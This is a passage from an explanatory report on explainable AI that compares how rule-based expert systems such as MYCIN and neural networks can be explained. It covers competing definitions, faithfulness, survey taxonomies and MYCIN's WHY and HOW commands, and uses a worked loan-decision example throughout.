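# Explainable AI for neural networks and rule-based systems: methods, surveys and what users need

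## What is explainable AI, and what has to be explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand the workings and outputs of AI systems. It includes methods for explaining existing systems and for designing systems that people can understand from the start. Under a technical specification from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025), an AI system is explainable when a particular human audience can understand the reasons for what it does. That audience might be a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, a bank customer who was refused a loan, an engineer looking for a bug, or a regulator.

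Researchers first worked seriously on explaining AI in the 1970s and 1980s, when many prominent AI programs were expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules that people had written. Interest then faded, but returned with machine learning, and above all with neural networks, whose inner workings are numbers that no person wrote. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, linked the revival to evidence that ethical concerns and a lack of trust were making people reluctant to use AI applications. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 works in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and used publication counts to date the topic's spread among researchers to 2017.

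### Rules and weights

A rule-based expert system has two main parts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an introduction to the medical advice program MYCIN, describes them as a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a case. A rule has the form "if A and B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it concludes B and then C. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the goal. To find out about C, it looks for a rule that concludes C, which requires B, then for a rule that concludes B, which requires A, and finally asks the user whether A is true. If A is true, the engine reaches the same conclusion as in forward chaining.

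Suppose a bank writes its lending policy as two rules. If the applicant has a good income and a steady job, then the applicant can afford the repayments. If the applicant can afford the repayments and does not have high debt, then approve the loan. For an applicant who meets all these conditions, the engine applies the first rule, adds "can afford the repayments" to its store of facts, applies the second rule and approves the loan. If the engine never reaches "approve", the bank refuses the loan.

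Each intermediate result here is a statement in the bank's own vocabulary, because somebody at the bank wrote the rules. A list of the rules the program used is almost enough to explain its result. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) noted in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that an explanation can consist of printing each rule, where the rules contain enough information to show why the program acted. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, call expert systems "inherently explainable" for the same reason. People can also inspect the rules before the program handles any case, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that medical experts examined and criticised individual rules without difficulty.

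A neural network consists of layers of small units rather than such statements. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the effect of changing one input could not depend on the others.

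A neural network learns its weights from data. Training usually starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples, and then applies backpropagation. The draft of the ISO/IEC specification describes backpropagation as using the error at the output layer to adjust the weights of the connections further back. The errors shrink over many rounds of small adjustments.

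A network's calculations can also be recorded in full, but the record is almost useless to a reader because it is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Nobody chose a particular weight to represent income or anything else; training arrived at it because it reduced the error in combination with all the other weights. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote in 2019 of hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and the largest language models have since grown to hundreds of billions of parameters. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes this problem from secrecy. It has one term for a system whose outputs are all an outsider can obtain, and another for a system that does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, which it says millions of parameters usually do not provide. Publishing the weights gives outsiders access to more than the outputs, but does not make the decision process intelligible.

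How easily a person can understand a model depends on its size as well as its type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that a person can work through a single-unit neural network mentally, but not a rule system with too many rules.

### A loan decision in two forms

A network small enough to check by hand makes the comparison exact. It takes three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: good income (I), steady job (E) and high debt (D). It computes

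score = 2I + E − 3D + 2·max(0, I + E − 1)

and the bank approves the loan if the score is 3 or more. The numbers 2, 1, −3 and 2 are weights. The term max(0, I + E − 1) is a hidden unit, meaning one that sits between the inputs and the output. It equals 1 when the applicant has both a good income and a steady job, and 0 in every other case. These weights are hand-picked round numbers. Training would more likely produce long decimals, and a hidden unit with no such tidy meaning.

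Applicant A has a good income, a steady job and high debt, or (1,1,1). The score is 2 + 1 − 3 + 2 = 2, and the bank refuses. Applicant B has a good income, no steady job and high debt, or (1,0,1). The score is 2 + 0 − 3 + 0 = −1, and the bank refuses again. Three yes/no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant:

| Good income (I) | Steady job (E) | High debt (D) | Hidden unit | Score | Decision |
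|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Refuse (Applicant B) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuse (Applicant A) |

Only one row reaches 3. The network therefore makes the same decisions as a single rule: approve if income is good, the job is steady and debt is not high. The bank's two chained rules also produce these decisions.

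The rule matches the network on every decision but does not describe what the network computes. The network gives A a score one point short of approval and B a score four points short, and the rule omits this difference. If the bank lowered its threshold to 2, the same network would approve A and anyone with a good income, no steady job and no high debt, and the rule would be wrong about these applicants. The eight decisions are also not enough to identify the calculation that produced them, because the plain sum I + E − D with a threshold of 2 gives the same approvals and refusals with different weights and no hidden unit.

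Listing every case worked because there were only eight. Thirty yes/no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and there are far more possible photographs or paragraphs of text than anyone could list. For networks of practical size, people need another way to find out what the model is doing, and they have to accept that the resulting explanation may be only partly right.

### Explainable to whom?

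Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call an AI explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that make the way it works "clear or easy to understand" for them. They started from a definition by D. Gunning of DARPA, the US defence research agency, under which XAI would help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They judged it incomplete because people also want explanations in order to check for unfairness, look for causes or work out whether a model will carry over to a new setting. They then turned to the dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear. Their final definition specifies an audience because both which details serve as reasons and whether those details make anything clear depend on the listener.

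On this view, a system can be called explainable only to a particular audience. A statistician can learn everything about the decision from the loan formula, but Applicant A can learn very little from it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that even a model as simple as linear regression, which predicts with a single weighted sum, may need added charts for readers who are not experts. They also acknowledge a drawback of the definition, which is that understanding is hard to measure objectively. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found that other definitions differ over where and why people need explanations, who receives them, what they contain and how they reach the reader.

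In the same survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, two terms that many writers use interchangeably. Interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer as it stands. Explainability is active and covers any action or procedure meant to clarify what the model does. The loan rule is interpretable in this sense, while a letter telling Applicant A that high debt was the obstacle is an example of explainability. The survey's usage is not entirely consistent, because its glossary also defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active.

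Other authors distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" differently, or not at all. Miller equates the two words, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use them interchangeably in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, keeps "interpretable" for models whose form the designer has restricted so that people can follow them, and "explainable" for the practice of building a second model to explain an opaque one. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user.

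The definition of "interpretable" can change what a developer has to do. If a bank's model must be interpretable in Rudin's sense, the bank may have to replace its neural network with a simpler model. If NIST's definition applies, the bank can often meet the requirement by telling customers why the system made a particular prediction.

The usage of "interpretable" and "explainable" shows little sign of settling. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework, reports that some authors think interpretable models are explainable by default, some think the reverse, and some treat the words as synonyms. In interviews with 15 people from industry and academia for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven accepted the words as interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals. The sample is small, but it leans towards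 the usage of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Formal definitions are also rare. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

The vocabulary for types of explanation is more consistent. A transparent model is one that people can understand from its own structure. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis after the model is complete. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify most current research as post-hoc, including, despite its name, mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a network's internal computations. Developers mostly apply post-hoc methods to opaque models, but they can also apply them to transparent ones.

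Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example that Applicant A was refused the loan because of high debt. A global explanation, such as the loan rule, describes how the model behaves in general. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which is an account of why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. The bank might justify its treatment of high debt with figures on past defaults, which are in neither the rule nor the weights.

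### Faithfulness and understandability

The definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues requires details or reasons that make the system's functioning clear, but it does not require the details to be true. Their glossary comes closer to requiring accuracy when it describes an explanation as both "an accurate proxy of the decision maker" and comprehensible to humans. An explanation can meet either of these requirements without meeting the other.

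The first is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies a sentence for each of a model's decisions. The sentences will sound right because training rewarded the generator for sounding like human explanations, but nothing ties them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning. The warning still applies now that language models write fluently about their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*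 (2026) repeats that a coherent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that led to the output.

An explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. Rudin observes that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a second model could mimic the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be wrongly told that the first model used race.

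The demands that an explanation be faithful to the model and easy to understand conflict. A printout of every weight in a large network is perfectly faithful but impossible to follow, while "the applicant had too much debt" is easy to follow but leaves out nearly everything. Rudin argues against explaining opaque models at all, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself and people could use it in the model's place, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, but they draw a milder conclusion. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use, instead of asking only whether it is faithful.

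## How do the main surveys map the field?

Surveys of XAI sort the literature by the models that need explaining and by the purpose of the explanations. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues is particularly detailed, with two taxonomies of methods and a list of nine goals.

### Models and kinds of explanation

The first taxonomy covers all of machine learning and begins by separating transparent models from post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define three levels of transparency. With an algorithmically transparent model, a person can follow how inputs become outputs, using mathematical tools if necessary. With a decomposable model, the person can also understand every input, parameter and calculation without such tools. A simulatable model meets both conditions and is simple enough to work through in one's head.

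On the post-hoc side, model-agnostic methods work on any model because they ignore its internal structure, while model-specific methods work only on certain types. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also divide post-hoc explanations into six kinds, which the loan network can illustrate:

- A text explanation tells Applicant A in a sentence that high debt was the obstacle.
- A visual explanation might be a chart of A's score with and without high debt.
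- A local explanation covers only part of the model's behaviour, such as its decisions on applicants with high debt.
- An explanation by example shows A the record of a similar applicant whom the bank also refused.
- An explanation by simplification replaces the network with an easier model that behaves in much the same way, such as the loan rule.
- A feature relevance explanation, or feature attribution, gives income, employment and debt a score each for their influence on the decision.

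The survey then states whether each family of models needs a post-hoc method. Six do not: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners, k-nearest neighbours (which classifies a case by the most similar known cases), general additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input) and Bayesian models (which link variables by probabilities).

Five families of models need a separate explanation method. For tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, researchers usually use simplification or feature relevance. For support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, they use simplification or local explanations. The other three families are types of neural network. Researchers usually explain ordinary multi-layer networks with simplification, feature relevance or visualisation. They use feature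 relevance or visualisation for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and feature relevance for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text.

These verdicts apply to whole families of models, regardless of a model's size. If a rule learner produces so many complicated rules that people need mathematical tools to inspect them, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues move it to the lowest level of transparency but still list it as needing no post-hoc method. The loan network has a hidden unit, so it belongs with the multi-layer networks, which the survey does not count as transparent at any level. Yet anyone can check all eight of its decisions by hand. The label "not needed" also fits poorly with the survey's remark that non-experts may need charts to understand linear regression.

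The second taxonomy covers only deep learning and extends an earlier classification by other researchers. One branch covers explanations of processing, or why a particular input led to a particular output. Another covers explanations of representation, or what information the network holds. The third covers networks designed to be easier to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compare processing to a program's execution trace and representation to its data structures. A developer looking for a fault may need either kind of explanation, depending on what went wrong.

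Both taxonomies classify machine-learning models, so neither has a branch for expert systems with hand-written rules.

### What the explanations are for

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that almost no two papers fully agree on what an explainable model should achieve. They sorted the stated aims into nine goals, matched each goal with its main audiences and listed the works that pursue it. The last column below shows the number of works for each goal, and one work can appear under several goals.

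| Goal | What the explanation should help people do | Main audiences | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to their own decision | All | 111 |
| Transferability | Judge where else the model, or knowledge from it, will apply | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Take part in improving a model without technical training | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
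| Confidence | Judge whether the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Detect bias and unfair treatment | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | Question or adjust the model | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
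| Causality | Find possible causes to test further | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Find out whether the model has stored private information | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

Informativeness accounts for nearly half of the entries, and privacy is almost absent. Several authors call trust the primary aim of explainable AI, yet only nine works appear under trustworthiness. Informativeness is also the least demanding goal, since almost any explanation gives somebody some information. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that the justification in nearly all papers on rule extraction is informativeness, in the form of a simpler view of what the model does internally.

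Applicant A would probably care most about fairness (14 works), privacy (1) and the chance to challenge the decision (8). Researchers have mostly neglected people in A's position, and the main exception is accessibility, with 31 works. However, the counts reflect the aims researchers stated, and a method from a paper on informativeness could still help someone uncover bias.

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), Adadi and Berrada's survey for researchers new to the topic, gives a shorter list of goals. As summarised in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, people want explanations so they can justify decisions to users, keep control of a system by avoiding errors, improve the system and discover new knowledge. The list doesn't treat fairness and privacy as separate goals, so someone checking a loan model for bias would be working on justification,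 control or both.

### What each survey counts as explanation research

The toolkit paper also describes a survey that matches popular methods, such as feature-importance scores and representative examples, to the kinds of explanation problem people face. This arrangement suits readers who know what needs explaining but not which method to use.

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles, which they found by searching Google Scholar for three phrases and then following the reference lists. They sorted the articles into reviews, discussions of concepts, new methods and evaluations of methods. More than 200 proposed new methods. They described each method by five properties: whether it applies during or after model building, whether it is local or global, what type of problem the model solves, what data the model takes in and what form the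 explanation takes. They also listed more than thirty qualities that researchers want from explanations. These include soundness (each part of an explanation is true of the system) and persuasiveness (the explanation convinces users to act), and a method could score well on one but badly on the other.

Nunes and Jannach (2020) give more attention to explanations in expert systems. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* covers systems that give advice, including expert systems and the recommender systems of online shops. Their search in August 2016 returned 1,209 papers, and they kept 217. Of these, 101 proposed a technique, 89 described a tool with an explanation facility, 22 evaluated explanations and 5 discussed foundations.

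Nunes and Jannach included only work on explaining particular decisions to end users, so they left out papers that turned neural networks into rules without showing how the rules would be presented to users as explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count rules that approximate a network as explanations without that requirement, and rule extraction is the most common approach among the model-agnostic methods in their survey.

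*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for DARPA's XAI programme, gives more attention to psychology and philosophy. It examines what makes an explanation good, drawing on research into causal reasoning, conversation and teamwork as well as computer science. It also covers the history of explanation in AI. Mueller and colleagues call the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s the first generation, and say these systems aimed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. An expanded edition added a section on experiments with human participants. Mueller and colleagues urge AI researchers to report such experiments as psychologists do, with details of the participants, instructions and control conditions, and to measure how well the person and the machine perform together.

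Mueller and colleagues describe their review as necessarily selective, whereas Nunes and Jannach followed a fixed search procedure to reduce the effect of their own preferences. A fixed procedure makes a survey easier to repeat, but researchers still choose the search terms and exclusion criteria.

### One method under several labels

Surveys that cover the same methods often classify them differently. LIME, a popular method that approximates an opaque model near one case with a simple linear model, is classified differently in the two taxonomies of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The first lists it under both simplification and local explanation, and the second lists it under explanations of processing, as a "linear proxy model". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies overlap. Some methods that the first taxonomy separates by network type share a category in the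 second, and some that share a category in the first appear under two in the second.

Surveys classify the same method differently. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found LIME listed variously under surrogate models, explanation by simplification and feature importance. Vilone and Longo sort methods by the form of the explanation and list LIME's output as "mixed".

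The surveys' different labels for LIME are mostly compatible because they describe different aspects of the method. LIME builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the original, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call simplification. It then uses the surrogate's weights to show which features mattered, so "feature importance" is also accurate.

Speith traces the problem to four ways of building a taxonomy. Some authors sort methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by altering its inputs and watching the output. Some sort by the result, such as feature scores or a surrogate model. Others use several independent properties, such as local or global scope. The rest mix these approaches, and Speith places the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in this group. The survey's list of post-hoc explanations includes "local" (a scope), "visual" (a format)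 and "simplification" (a procedure). Readers may take these categories to be mutually exclusive, although Speith thinks LIME could plausibly fit simplification, feature relevance, visual and local explanation at once.

Other conflicts between taxonomies are harder to resolve. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both score the inputs of a neural network. In Speith's comparison, one taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as a method that alters inputs and integrated gradients as one that uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in each input. Another groups integrated gradients with the methods that alter inputs, and DeepLIFT with those that exploit the network's structure. Both classifications of integrated gradients have some support, because the method adds up gradients taken at a series of altered inputs.

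Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that lists each property of a method separately. LIME, for example, would be listed as post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. It would also be listed as working by altering inputs and as producing both a surrogate model and feature scores. This removes the apparent contradictions but makes every method's description longer. One earlier proposal has more than thirty such properties, which Speith considers too many to provide an overview. He also suggests a searchable database of methods and a decision tree to help people choose one.

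Other authors have tried to fix the taxonomies. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) collected terms from more than 70 surveys, merged the synonyms and arranged the result by the steps of building an explanation system. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that existing taxonomies rest mainly on subjective preferences, and defines categories mathematically instead. For example, it defines an explanation method as "forward-based" if the method's inputs include the parameters of the model it explains. Such definitions can determine whether a method belongs to a category, but not which categories are worth having, because a programmer designing a new method and a bank choosing one need different things from a taxonomy.

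### What researchers have published since

Newer surveys describe the field much as older ones did. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) gives almost the same list of interpretable models as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but divides post-hoc methods into only two broad groups, those that explain with altered or similar examples and those that score features. Kabir, Hossain and Andersson (2025), in *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched two databases for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 3,173 papers before screening. They list among the main unsolved problems the lack of a universal definition and of standard measures for evaluating explanations, both of which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had asked for in 2019.

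*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers a different part of the literature. It reviews 100 articles that report user studies, selected from searches of eight databases. The review is meant to include older technology that also provides explanations, such as conventional search engines and warnings about fraudulent emails.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give the most detailed counts for recent machine-learning research. They selected 617 papers by searching abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns, then using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each paper was mainly about explainability. They used the same model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

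By this count, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method. While 56% tested faithfulness, only 11% reported a user study, and 11% gave formal definitions. The most common topic was concept-based explanation (31%), which describes a model's behaviour in terms of ideas people recognise, for example how stripes affect whether a network identifies a zebra. Mechanistic interpretability (19%) and feature attribution (18%) came next.

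These topics suggest that research is shifting towards the inside of the network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had found that local explanations and feature relevance were becoming the usual choices for deep networks. Much of the newer work would fall under representation in their second taxonomy, and concept-based explanation has no category of its own among their six kinds of explanation. The appendix by Moshkovitz and colleagues also shows that the share of mechanistic interpretability rose from one year to the next at each of the three conferences they studied, most recently from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

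Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before agreeing on what the methods should achieve. They say deep learning could advance through experiment before theory because its researchers could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks, while explainability researchers have no comparably clear signal.

The older counts also include far more papers on methods than on evaluation. Of the 217 papers that Nunes and Jannach selected, 190 presented techniques or tools and only 22 were primarily evaluations. The surveys' categories differ too much to establish a trend over time, but the imbalance predates most research on explaining deep networks.

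The exact percentages from Moshkovitz and colleagues deserve less confidence. To check the language model, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). The model gave more than 12,000 answers, and a sample of 25 is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would hardly affect the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is about as large as the 11% figures for user studies and formal definitions. Errors may be rarer on simple questions, such as whether a paper reports a user study, but the check was too small to show this.

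The wording of the questions seems to have affected one result. The model classed about half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation of opaque models. Moshkovitz and colleagues count concept-based methods and mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, which would suggest a much larger post-hoc share. The model recorded how authors described their own papers, and those authors may use "interpretable" more loosely.

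The choice of conferences also affects the results, because Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common. In a smaller check on one computer-vision and one language-processing conference from 2025, about 19% and 20% of the papers reported user studies, while formal definitions were even rarer than in the main sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues also count research on network internals that aims only at scientific understanding, though they largely exempt it from their criticism, so some of the papers without user studies may never have been intended for users.

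Search terms limit every survey of this kind. The keyword filter used by Moshkovitz and colleagues would exclude a paper that describes its subject only as "attribution" or "saliency". Keyword searches can also easily miss work from the expert-system era, which usually used the term "explanation" rather than "explainable AI". Vilone and Longo partly made up for this by following reference lists, and Nunes and Jannach did so by searching for "explanation" together with "expert system".

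## How did rule-based expert systems explain their conclusions?

Rule-based expert systems explained a conclusion by showing the user the rules that had led to it. One example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s. It diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended antibiotics. A doctor answered its questions at a terminal and could respond to any of them by asking why the program needed the information.

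### From goals to questions

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe describes how MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining from a single top-level rule, which was to choose drugs if the patient had an organism that required treatment. To test this condition, MYCIN looked for rules that could conclude that an organism required treatment. Rule 090 could, but only if the organism was causing significant disease. Under Rule 038, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where the sample had come from, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

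Two procedures called each other to produce this chain. One checked the conditions of a rule in order, and the other obtained any missing values. For laboratory results, the second procedure asked the doctor first and tried rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters that a doctor would also have to infer, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. When a condition was false, MYCIN dropped the rule without checking the remaining conditions.

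MYCIN therefore asked nearly every question because some rule needed the answer. The exceptions were a few basic questions about each new culture or organism, which it asked straight away because doctors found it annoying when they came up late.

### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so the experts gave each MYCIN rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1. The sign showed whether the evidence was for or against the conclusion, with positive meaning for. Facts had certainty factors too, and doctors could attach one to an answer they were unsure of.

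MYCIN calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's own certainty factor. In one of Shortliffe's examples, the conditions are that an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), with a certainty of 1.0, rod-shaped (0.8) and aerobic (0.6). A rule with a factor of 0.8 uses all three to classify the organism as a member of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The conclusion gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

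When two rules make positive contributions, a and b, to the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as a + b(1 − a). A second contribution of 0.5 would raise the certainty from 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The new evidence closes half the remaining gap to 1, so the total can approach 1 but never exceed it.

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains that a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes a belief, although it looks like a probability. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.95, which does not mean that the conclusion has a 95% chance of being true. The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report had a factor of 0.5, the three together would give 0.875, even if they all repeated the same telephone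 interview. A program could therefore accurately list all the rules it had used and still mislead the user about the strength of the evidence.

### Asking WHY and HOW

MYCIN kept a record of each consultation, called the history tree. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism. The node stored any question the program had asked, the rules it had tried, and why any rules had failed. If a rule needed another fact, the goal of finding that fact became a new node underneath.

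*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor could move around this tree. In the example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates the question as it has interpreted it, gives its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and then prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part covers what the program has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part is that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

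When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal, from finding the organism's category to finding its identity. It prints Rule 003, which compares the organism with the members of its category. In another consultation, shown in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a third WHY leads to the question of which organisms require treatment, near the top of the goal tree.

HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. MYCIN numbers each statement in its explanations, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it concluded that the organism is facultative. MYCIN answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The doctor then asks for the basis for saying that the organism is gram-negative, and MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11. If the doctor keeps asking HOW, each line of reasoning eventually ends in something the doctor typed or a fact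 stored in the program.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this part of the project, WHY began as a debugging command that Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added the history tree and HOW.

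### Turning rules into English

The team built the rules from a library of about 60 basic functions and gave each function a template with blanks for its arguments, so a new rule made from existing functions didn't need a separately written explanation. For example, one condition of Rule 009 reads (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) in LISP. The template for SAME has the general form "the [attribute] of [object] is [value]", and CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering, so the condition is translated as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg".

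MYCIN could also use the templates to search its own rules. The template for CONCLUDE, the function that draws a conclusion, had a slot for the value concluded. To find every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the program took the rules about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in that slot.

MYCIN also used this kind of search to explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. In one consultation, the doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule requires a coccus, a round bacterium. MYCIN has already established that the organism is not a coccus, so it never tried the rule. When the doctor asks how it ruled out a coccus, MYCIN answers that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

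Some of the answers about certainty are harder to interpret. When asked how it concluded that an organism is *E. coli*, MYCIN lists three rules with running totals of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The reader has to work backwards through the combining formula to find the strength of the later rules, which is about 0.15 for the second and 0.42 for the third.

### What Applicant A would see

A MYCIN-style program could run the bank's two lending rules in the same way. It would start from the goal of approving the loan and try Rule 2, the approval rule. It would then use Rule 1 to find out whether the applicant can afford the repayments.

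| Step | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Good income? (Rule 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Steady job? (Rule 1) | Yes | No |
| Can afford the repayments? | Yes, by Rule 1 | Not established |
| High debt? (Rule 2) | Yes | Never asked |
| Why was there no approval? | Rule 2 failed on its second condition, no high debt | Rule 2 failed on its first condition, because Rule 1 failed on the steady job |

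A's short trace is useful because it shows that the bank accepted A's income and job, and that debt was the only obstacle. B's trace is just as accurate but less helpful. B also has high debt, but the program stopped before checking it. If B found a steady job and applied again, the bank would refuse again because of the debt. If the bank had put the debt condition first in Rule 2, both applicants would have heard about debt, and B would have heard nothing about the job.

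### Why a rule trace is faithful

A rule trace is a faithful explanation because the program records the rules as it applies them, so the trace shows the rules that produced the result. If an expert edits a rule, the explanation changes too. Post-hoc methods for neural networks do not guarantee faithful explanations.

The guarantee of an accurate explanation covers only what is in the rules. MYCIN's method for choosing among drugs was originally ordinary LISP code, which the explanation program could not read. Scott and colleagues also note that MYCIN did not read the code of its own rule interpreter, the part that decides which rules to try. Programmers built their knowledge of the interpreter into a separate routine for each type of question. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN could have given a false account of why it had skipped a rule. Even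 an accurate trace showed only that a rule had applied, not the medical reasons for believing it.

Faithful traces also became harder to read as the program grew. MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. When a doctor asked how it had used one fact, whether the organism needed oxygen, the answer cited 17 rules. Three had used the fact and five had failed because of it. The other nine would have used it but failed for other reasons. MYCIN listed the rules only by number and let the doctor ask why any of them had failed, so the answer was short but meant little without further questions.

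The team partly addressed this with rule models, which are automatic summaries of what a group of rules has in common. If a user asked how MYCIN recognises *Pseudomonas*, the program could display the factors that the relevant rules generally use (the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape) and then list the rules. This summary describes the program's general approach, but a doctor would still need the individual rules to check a particular diagnosis.

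### Explanations in current logic programs

Much of the recent work on explaining rules concerns answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program consists of rules and constraints, and software called a solver looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that fit them. A program can have one answer set, several or none. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys the explanation methods for these programs.

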